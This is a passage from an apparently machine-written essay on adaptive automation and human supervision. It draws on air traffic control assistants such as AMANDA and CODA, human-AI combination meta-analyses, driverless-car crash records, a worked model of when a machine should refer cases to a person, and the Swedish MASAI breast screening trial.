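
The machine's solution is correct for the pair it was given, and the controller's plan solves both conflicts with one instruction, but together they recreate the conflict between A and B. A controller busy enough to need the machine's help may not notice. One who notices in time can delay B by another two minutes or turn C instead, but either remedy is less efficient than the original plan.

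SAINTEX's designers tried to prevent this by making a conflict shareable only if no other aircraft would enter a large zone around the pair, which helps to explain why so few conflicts were shareable. This precaution can still fail, because a controller may include an aircraft in a problem for reasons not evident from its current path, such as expecting its pilot to ask to climb. Guiost, Debernard and colleagues (2008) recall in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace* that SAINTEX sometimes hampered controllers because its strategies conflicted with theirs.

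### The common frame of reference

Two controllers working together can avoid such clashes because they have a common frame of reference. This is a representation of the situation that people build, mostly by talking, when they cooperate. In the Valenciennes model, it consists of information about the traffic, the problems in it, strategies for solving them, exact solutions, and the commands that carry out those solutions.

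In one exchange the group recorded, a controller told a colleague to look at two aircraft, and ten seconds later the colleague replied that one should turn behind the other. The first remark added a problem to their common frame of reference, and the second added a strategy. Neither controller had yet chosen an angle or a time. SAINTEX displayed its proposed solution but could not take in a controller's strategy.

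*Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation* analysed what two radar controllers said to each other while managing heavy traffic in a single simulated sector, to find out what a machine would need to share. Debernard and colleagues describe a similar experiment with six teams, each with one planning controller and two radar controllers. Each radar controller could instruct only their own aircraft, so the two had to cooperate whenever a conflict involved an aircraft from each side.

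Controllers offered information without being asked in 58% of the coded exchanges, while only 15% of exchanges were requests. When their views of the situation clashed, a controller imposed a view in 58% of cases, accepted the other's in 19% and negotiated in 23%. Imposing and accepting take less time than negotiating, which matters in heavy traffic. Negotiation mainly concerned strategy, so a machine that chooses its own strategy takes over the part of the work that controllers negotiated about most.

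The timing of communication also seemed to matter. One team shared a lot of information early and had few clashes later. Another said little at first and had to sort out its disagreements when the aircraft were already close to conflict. This compares only two teams, and the second may have been less skilled, but it suggests why a display that shows plans early could help.

### From task allocation to function delegation

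SPECTRA used dynamic task allocation. Its designers defined the task in advance as resolving a conflict between two aircraft, and either the controller or the machine did all of it. The next project, AMANDA, used dynamic function delegation, in which the controllers defined the problem and the strategy, and the machine did a limited part of the work within them.

Controllers using AMANDA first grouped aircraft on a shared display. They could then enter a directive, such as turning one aircraft behind another, and a program called STAR calculated when and how far to turn it. If the new path would bring it too close to another aircraft, STAR added that aircraft to the group as a warning. The controllers could change the directive, add constraints, tell STAR to ignore an aircraft they would handle themselves, or let STAR send the instructions.

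In the three-aircraft example, the controller would put A, B and C in one group and direct B to pass behind the other two. STAR would calculate the detour. It would not need to delay A, because the controller had already chosen which aircraft should change course.

Function delegation gives the controllers more to do before they get any help. They have to enter a strategy that they might otherwise have kept in their heads, and early in a problem they may not have settled on one. Delegation reduces workload only if the machine saves the controllers more effort than instructing it requires.

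### The AMANDA evaluation

Hoc and Debernard published their 2002 paper before the evaluation was finished, and Debernard and colleagues reported the results in 2009. Three pairs of professional controllers each spent two days with the system, handling twice the usual traffic in 45-minute simulations.

The controllers worked in three arrangements. In the first, they had the shared display but not STAR. In the second, the planning controller grouped the aircraft and chose a strategy, and the radar controller decided whether to accept, change or refuse STAR's solution. In the third, the planning controller only grouped the aircraft, and the radar controller chose the strategy as well.

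Controllers reported significantly more workload in the third arrangement than in the first. The second did not differ significantly from either. With only six people, the test could detect a difference only if nearly everyone's ratings changed in the same direction, so it could have missed a real benefit. Still, Guiost and colleagues had written in 2008 that delegation and the shared display decreased workload, and these ratings do not show that STAR did so.

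Records of the controllers' activity suggest that the second arrangement worked better. In that arrangement, the planning controllers did more than when STAR was off, but the radar controllers' total activity stayed about the same, because they gave fewer instructions to aircraft and spent more time managing the shared display. In the third arrangement, the radar controllers did more than they had without STAR. As in SPECTRA, it was better for the planning controller to decide what the machine should do.

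The controllers used the display for 93% of conflicts. When STAR was available, they entered a directive or a delayed instruction for 75% of the groups, and they delegated 63% of those groups to STAR. They let STAR finish in only 24% of the delegated cases. Out of every 100 groups, they therefore delegated about 47 and let STAR finish about 11.

Controllers often took over the last step because they wanted to put aircraft back on course sooner than STAR would. STAR kept aircraft at least 12 nautical miles apart, although the standard was 6. Debernard and colleagues see these interventions as evidence that the controllers were still monitoring the conflicts properly. That is reasonable, and the interventions are better evidence than a questionnaire would be. But STAR's wide margin also gave the controllers extra work and a reason to keep watching, and a better-tuned program might remove both.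 The margin also helps to explain why fuel consumption was usually lowest without STAR, although the difference was only 1 to 2%.

Guiost and colleagues report that the simulator's conflict alert never sounded, despite the double traffic. This encouraging result can't be attributed to STAR, because the alert did not sound when STAR was off either.

The evaluation's biggest gap is that no arrangement used SAINTEX or removed the shared display. It therefore can't show whether function delegation works better than task allocation, or whether AMANDA works better than an ordinary control room. It does show that professional controllers could use the system in heavy traffic, and it identifies who should set the system's strategy. The controllers found the interface awkward, and the researchers called for a larger experiment.

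### Help that comes and goes with the traffic

A simpler trigger is the amount of traffic. In a 1997 experiment, Brian Hilburn, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave controllers a computer aid for planning aircraft descents. The aid was always available, never available, or available only when traffic was heavy. The researchers measured workload partly by the size of the controllers' pupils.

In heavy traffic, pupil size was about the same whether the controllers always had the aid or never had it. This may mean that constant help made no difference, or that the controllers' pupils were already fully dilated. The physiological measurements suggested that providing the aid only in heavy traffic kept workload under better control. With this arrangement, the controllers also did the planning themselves in quiet periods, which kept them involved. The researchers suggested that designers might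 have to accept a smaller reduction in workload to keep controllers involved.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology used a more ambitious trigger, based on the quality of the controller's decisions. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* found that more adaptive support made participants more frustrated and less willing to accept it, without improving their workload ratings. The researchers blamed the difficulty of inferring what a person intends. They thought it more promising to help controllers combine information while leaving all the decisions to them.

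In the three-aircraft example, a controller who leaves A on course because B is about to turn may appear to have missed a conflict if the controller's intention isn't known. A machine that counts aircraft can't misread the controller's plan this way, because it doesn't judge it. The machine may still offer unneeded help, but that is easier to ignore than an intervention in a decision.

### CODA and the tasks around the edges

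A current European project avoids much of this difficulty by not letting the machine work on conflicts. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe CODA, an assistant for routine tasks, in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. CODA is not allowed to detect or resolve conflicts, keep aircraft apart, handle emergencies, or take over tasks for any flight involved in a suspected conflict.

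| CODA may help with | The controller must keep |
|---|---|
| A routine change of the code that identifies an aircraft on radar | The same change in an abnormal situation |
| Assigning a standard arrival route | Choosing a route to resolve a conflict |
| Giving pilots standard information | Giving information that is ambiguous or critical to safety |
| Preparing a routine handover to the next sector | Negotiating an unusual handover |
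| Adjusting speed to smooth the flow of traffic | Adjusting speed to keep aircraft apart |

In the last row, the instruction is the same in both columns and only its purpose differs. To stay within its limits, CODA must still infer why a controller would change an aircraft's speed. But it can leave doubtful cases alone, and a mistake with a routine task should do less harm than one with a conflict.

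CODA has three modes. In manual mode it only monitors and informs. In "Proactive-Light" it recommends taking a task and waits for approval, and in "Proactive-Strong" it takes the task unless the controller vetoes it. Three measures determine the mode. They are the complexity of the traffic, the number of pending tasks, and an estimate of the controller's mental state from bodily and behavioural signals. The software rates each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future, and combines the two ratings:

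score = (weight of the present × current rating) + (weight of the future × predicted rating)

The weights add up to 1. If they are equal, traffic that is medium now and about to become high scores 2.5. The software uses the highest of the three scores, so a high score on one measure is enough to bring help. To prevent rapid switching, it has separate thresholds for increasing and reducing help, and a score must stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time.

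CODA can use its strongest mode only while its estimate of the controller's mental state is reliable. If the estimate becomes unreliable, CODA moves down a mode under the published rules, from strong to light or from light to manual. Veyrié and colleagues regard this as the cautious choice, but if a sensor came loose during a traffic peak, the controller would lose help when there was most to do. It would be safer to stop CODA from taking on new tasks and let it finish the ones it already had.

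### What controllers asked for

The designers held three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. Apart from the researchers, 13 people took part, including eight experienced controllers who worked as instructors. They wanted to see what CODA was doing and to look up what each task label meant. They also wanted its information on the radar screen, with a symbol beside anything CODA had changed.

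The prototype gave the instructors five seconds to veto a task, which they considered much too short. They suggested 10 or preferably 15 seconds, and wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA started on it. They also asked for five or six minutes' notice of a change of mode, because it would affect their plans. These figures come from the final workshop, which only two of the eight instructors attended, so they are only a starting point for tests.

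The controllers also did not want to spend time checking the assistant, but they recommended using it in moderation to keep their skills. Not checking it would encourage complacency, which is a problem if CODA makes mistakes. Skipping checks is easier to accept for a standard arrival route than for a conflict, which is a good reason to begin with routine tasks. Skill loss is less of a concern than with SAINTEX, because controllers would still resolve every conflict themselves. But they would have fewer routine exchanges, and those exchanges may help them keep track of each flight.

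CODA is a research prototype, not an approved control-room system. Veyrié and colleagues specify how it should behave and report what controllers thought of it, but do not measure its effect on workload, situation awareness or performance. They refer to a companion paper by Bonelli and colleagues (2025) for preliminary trials with users. They expect CODA to leave controllers more attention for keeping aircraft apart. A trial could test this by counting how many conflicts controllers detect late when they use CODA, when they work manually, and when they use a version that always takes over the same routine tasks.

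## When does full automation do better than keeping a person involved?

All of the air traffic systems kept a controller in charge. But if people are bad at checking reliable machines, and a period of manual control improves their checking only temporarily, designers could instead try to build machines that nobody has to check.

### The case for removing the supervisor

This defence of full automation requires only that the machine, even if imperfect, does better alone than with a real supervisor, who will sometimes be tired, busy or bored.

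The gauge experiments seem to count against full automation, because even complacent participants caught some of the faults that the computer missed. A supervisor who can only catch extra faults may cost money but does not make the machine's results worse. Anyone who wants to remove the supervisor to improve safety therefore has to explain how the supervisor does harm.

One possible reason full automation can do better is that a supervisor who can overrule the machine will sometimes replace a correct decision with a wrong one. In the 2002 collision over Germany, for example, one crew followed the air traffic controller instead of their collision-avoidance system, which was right. Another is that having a supervisor encourages companies to sell machines that aren't good enough to work alone, because someone is officially there to handle what the machine can't. Without that person, the company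 would have to improve the machine or restrict where it operates.

### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted that automation isolates crews and can erode their skills, but he blamed its design rather than the amount of it. He argued that automatic systems were powerful enough to take over routine control but could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed. He thought designers should make them either less intelligent or more intelligent.

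One of his examples is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak that was unbalancing the aircraft, but the flight engineer noticed an odd fuel reading and mentioned it to the captain, who saw that the control wheel was turned to the right.

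Norman compares a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to a first officer. The first officer would probably mention that the aircraft needed more and more correction, whereas the autopilot corrects it without telling the captain.

Norman's third example makes this comparison less convincing. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer warned that the approach was too low and got no answer, but the captain, who ran the airline and had just hired him, rarely answered anyway. Norman uses the crash to show that poor feedback is dangerous even without automation, but it also shows that a human colleague does not reliably provide the conversation he wanted machines to imitate.

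Better feedback is also harder to design than it sounds. In both autopilot cases the information was already in the cockpit, because an autopilot turns the same control wheel as the pilots. When Norman took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. A programmer could easily write an alert for that leak, but the next problem would involve a different system. An autopilot would have to monitor its own monitoring to recognise any unusual trend, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build one that could.

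Norman's argument supports full automation only if equipment never fails and can handle every situation. In that case, he wrote, operators and feedback would both be unnecessary. Until then, designers should assume that errors will happen and keep operators informed. In a later essay on cars, Norman criticised laws that required a trained driver to sit ready to take over. He argued that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors learn to expect it to work.

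### Does dividing up the work make sense?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the assumption that a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest unchanged. Critics and defenders of full automation can share this assumption. It is built into the Fitts lists, which follow the principle "men are better at, machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so deciding who does what doesn't address its real effects. They think the more pressing problem is how to make people and machines get along.

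This objection still applies when the supervisor is removed. A taxi company without drivers still needs people to maintain the cars, help passengers and deal with stranded vehicles, and a designer who only removes the driver will not have planned for their work. But the objection doesn't show that the new arrangement is worse. Researchers can still measure whether people, machines or combinations of the two get the best results.

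### Combinations compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two combined. It compared each combination with whichever did better alone. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the measure Johnson used for adaptive automation. A positive value means the combination did better.

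| Combination compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
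| The better of the two, when that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse, as a defender of full automation would expect. When the person was better, the combination did better than either alone.

One team ran experiments with the same design on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

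The pair's accuracy depends heavily on that judgement. If people and the AI made independent errors, and the pair always chose the right answer when either of them had it, they would be right about 88% of the time on reviews and 95% on birds. People came close to this ideal with the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than if they had accepted everything the AI suggested.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the analysis mostly tests that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect size (g) was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The baseline also slightly disadvantages the combined systems, because the researchers picked the better performer, human or AI, after seeing the results, while an organisation has to choose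 beforehand.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 they had covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

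Combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the labour. This fits the idea that the problem is giving the person the final decision on everything. But the researchers call this analysis exploratory, because the experiments that divided the labour may also have differed from the others in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

These experiments measure average performance on tasks with known answers, so they are good evidence about routine decisions but weak evidence about whether a person could rescue the system in a situation nobody had prepared for.

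### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The more AI outperforms people at a task, the more tempting it is to leave people out. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to make a diagnosis. It starts with a patient's initial complaint, then asks questions and orders tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex published cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%.

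The physicians in the study worked individually. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, cases as complex as the published ones are usually reviewed by specialists or medical teams, which the study did not include. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the exchanges were simulated in writing. If a patient's file lacked an answer, software could generate a finding that nobody had observed in the patient.

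The AI outperformed these physicians, but that doesn't show how well they would do with its help. Based on the 2024 meta-analysis, physicians using the AI would probably do better than physicians alone but worse than the AI alone. That pattern is an average, though, and a doctor at the bedside may notice things that a written simulation leaves out. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which the system will talk to real patients and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. Unless some doctors can also use the recommendations, that study won't test how doctors perform with the AI either.

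### Taxis without drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so its crash record can show how a machine performs without a supervisor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo also publishes its own comparison, with data to June 2026.

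| Compared with human drivers | IIHS study | Waymo's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271 million |
| Crashes that people would typically report to the police | 68% fewer | |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | | 95% fewer |

To make the comparison fair, the IIHS researchers had to judge which of the companies' many minor incidents an ordinary driver would have reported. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 crashes per million miles, and at that rate Waymo's cars would have had about 200. Misjudgments by the researchers are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in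 Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's figure implies that its cars had about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The record has important limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that during the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. And the benchmark is the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, sleepy or driving old cars, so it is easier to beat than an alert driver in a modern car would be.

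Waymo also chooses where its cars operate. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reported that the company paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how the cars handled construction sites. In a confusing scene, a car can request advice from remote staff, though its software keeps driving. The crash rates therefore come from cars that have human help available and operate in areas the company selected, so they don't show that the same cars could drive anywhere without people.

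### Cars that need a supervising driver

Many private cars can steer and control their speed but need a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that this partial automation prevents crashes. In one of its studies, Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without them. Adding automatic speed control brought the reduction to 54%, and adding automatic lane-centring brought it to 62%.

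The extra reduction may not be a benefit of partial automation, because it was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely use the system. The better-equipped cars were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. BMWs with partial automation showed no significant reduction in the lane-departure crashes that IIHS examined. The crash records did not show whether anyone had switched the system on. The cars were five to eleven years old, so newer systems may be better.

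Tesla's records don't show whether newer systems are safer. Clubic's *Tesla recense 207 accidents avec l'Autopilot ou le FSD* reports that Tesla disclosed 207 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems in May 2026, its highest monthly total. Without independent mileage figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether crashes per mile are rising or falling.

Individual crashes are hard to interpret too. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with the system on, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not confirmed it was on.

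Emergency braking has a much better record than partial automation. Alexandra Mueller reports in *Advanced driver assistance* that systems that warn the driver and then brake automatically cut rear-end crashes in half, while warnings alone cut them by 27%. Emergency braking steps in while a person drives, much as Fitts and his colleagues proposed in 1951, whereas partial automation does the driving and the person is supposed to step in.

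Cars therefore seem to benefit from a machine that backs up the driver, and from one that replaces the driver on suitable roads, but the benefit of one that the driver has to supervise is unclear. This fits Norman's claim that partway to full automation is the worst place to stop. It doesn't prove that supervision is to blame, though, because robotaxis carry expensive sensors and drive on city streets, while drivers mostly use partial automation on highways.

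A better test would compare the same software with and without a supervising driver. IIHS judged that 25 of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened during supervised driving, but it gives no mileage for that driving, so the two crash rates can't be compared.

### Passing on the difficult cases

A company can let a machine decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a person, instead of having the machine handle everything or a person watch everything. This is dynamic task allocation, with each case treated as a separate task.

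Let m be the machine's chance of error on a case, h the person's chance of error, C the cost of an error, and k the cost of a handover, including delay and the person's time. Then

expected cost if the machine decides = m × C

expected cost if the person decides = k + h × C

The machine should pass the case on if the first cost is higher than the second, which means if

m > h + k ÷ C

Suppose that an error counts as a loss of 100, a handover counts as a loss of 2, and the person errs in 5% of cases. Handing a case to the person then has an expected loss of 2 + 5 = 7, so the machine should hand it over when its own chance of error exceeds 7%. If complacency raises the person's error rate to 15%, the expected loss and the threshold rise to 17 and 17%, so the person should get fewer cases.

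Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the same costs. The machine has a 1% chance of error on each of 900 easy cases, 10% on each of 80 harder ones and 40% on each of the remaining 20.

| Allocation | Total cost if the person errs in 5% of cases | Total cost if the person errs in 15% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Person decides everything | 7,000 | 17,000 |
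| Person gets the 100 cases above the 7% threshold | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| Person gets the 20 cases above the 17% threshold | 1,840 | 2,040 |

Referring 100 cases to a careful person costs much less than full automation. Referring the same cases to a complacent person costs slightly more than full automation, but referring only the 20 hardest still saves money. A designer who sets the referral threshold using the person's performance in a short, well-supervised trial could therefore make the system worse than the machine alone.

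The person's error rate must also be measured on the kind of case that the machine passes on. Someone who errs in 5% of all cases might err in 20% of the difficult ones, which would raise the threshold to 22%. The rate can also change with the allocation, because a person who sees only 20 cases in 1,000 gets less practice than one who sees 100, and may get worse at them. Dekker and Woods's objection applies here, because the formula treats the person's skill as fixed when the automation may be changing it.

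The machine also has to estimate its chance of error accurately. Suppose it wrongly puts that chance at 3% for the 20 hardest cases and keeps them. With a careful person, the total cost rises from 1,600 to 2,260, and most of the saving over full automation disappears. Unfamiliar cases are the most worrying, because the machine's past results are a poor guide to its reliability on them.

### Breast screening in Sweden

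A large Swedish trial called MASAI varied the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. Two normally read each one, but in the trial an AI system first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored from 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI also supported the radiologists' decisions.

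The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The figures below come from HealthDay (2026), the medical reference service Epocrates and an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

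| Result | With AI, one or two readers | Without AI, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arrangement also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, to roughly 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2. The trial was designed to test whether interval cancers would become unacceptably more common, and they did not. The 12% fall in their rate was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

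The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which appear before the next screening. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Finding those cancers early may still have helped, since most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, though some might never have caused harm.

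MASAI is good evidence that hospitals can concentrate human effort on high-risk cases without losing accuracy. It did not test full automation, because a radiologist read every scan. It also did not separate the benefit of the risk scores from the benefit of the AI's support for the radiologists' decisions.

The AI's scores also suggest that hospitals should be slow to leave lower-risk scans unread. In the study of different versions, the version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. A hospital that automatically cleared every scan with a lower score would therefore miss about one in eight of the cancers that screening now finds. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, but did no better with interval cancers, some of which may not have been visible on the earlier scan.

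ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study described in *AI software as a third reader*, used the AI as a check on people. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design kept the AI from influencing the first two readings and performed better than conventional reading, but two radiologists still had to read every scan.

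### Conditions that favour each side

The case for full automation is strongest when the machine is clearly more reliable than the person on the decisions it will face. Giving a person the final say will then tend to make routine decisions worse. If the person is the better judge, or can recognise the machine's mistakes, keeping both is likely to produce better decisions. Average scores are not enough to choose between these arrangements if some errors are far more harmful than others.

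Keeping a person involved makes more sense in novel cases, because a machine's record covers only conditions like those it has already operated in. Waymo's 271 million miles are strong evidence of how its cars perform on city streets in its service areas, but only weak evidence of how they would perform on a snowy mountain road. However, a person has the advantage only if they have the skill and information to improvise, and automation may have reduced both.

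The time a person needs to take over can make full automation the better choice. In the rule for passing cases to a person, delay raises the penalty for a handover. If the penalty is 95 for a handover and 100 for an error, the machine's chance of error would have to reach 100% to justify a handover, so even a machine that is almost certain to be wrong should keep the case. When there are only seconds to act, as in Inagaki's take-off example, a mediocre machine may therefore do better than an excellent person who is not ready.

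If a machine can detect when it has reached its limits and make itself safe, people can be on call without watching it constantly. Mueller notes that US states that allow cars to operate without a licensed driver on board generally require the cars to be able to stop on the shoulder or reach some other "minimal risk condition". A taxi that stops and alerts a remote worker gives that worker time to understand the problem. An airliner can't pull over, so its automation must either handle the problem or hand it to a pilot who is ready to fly.
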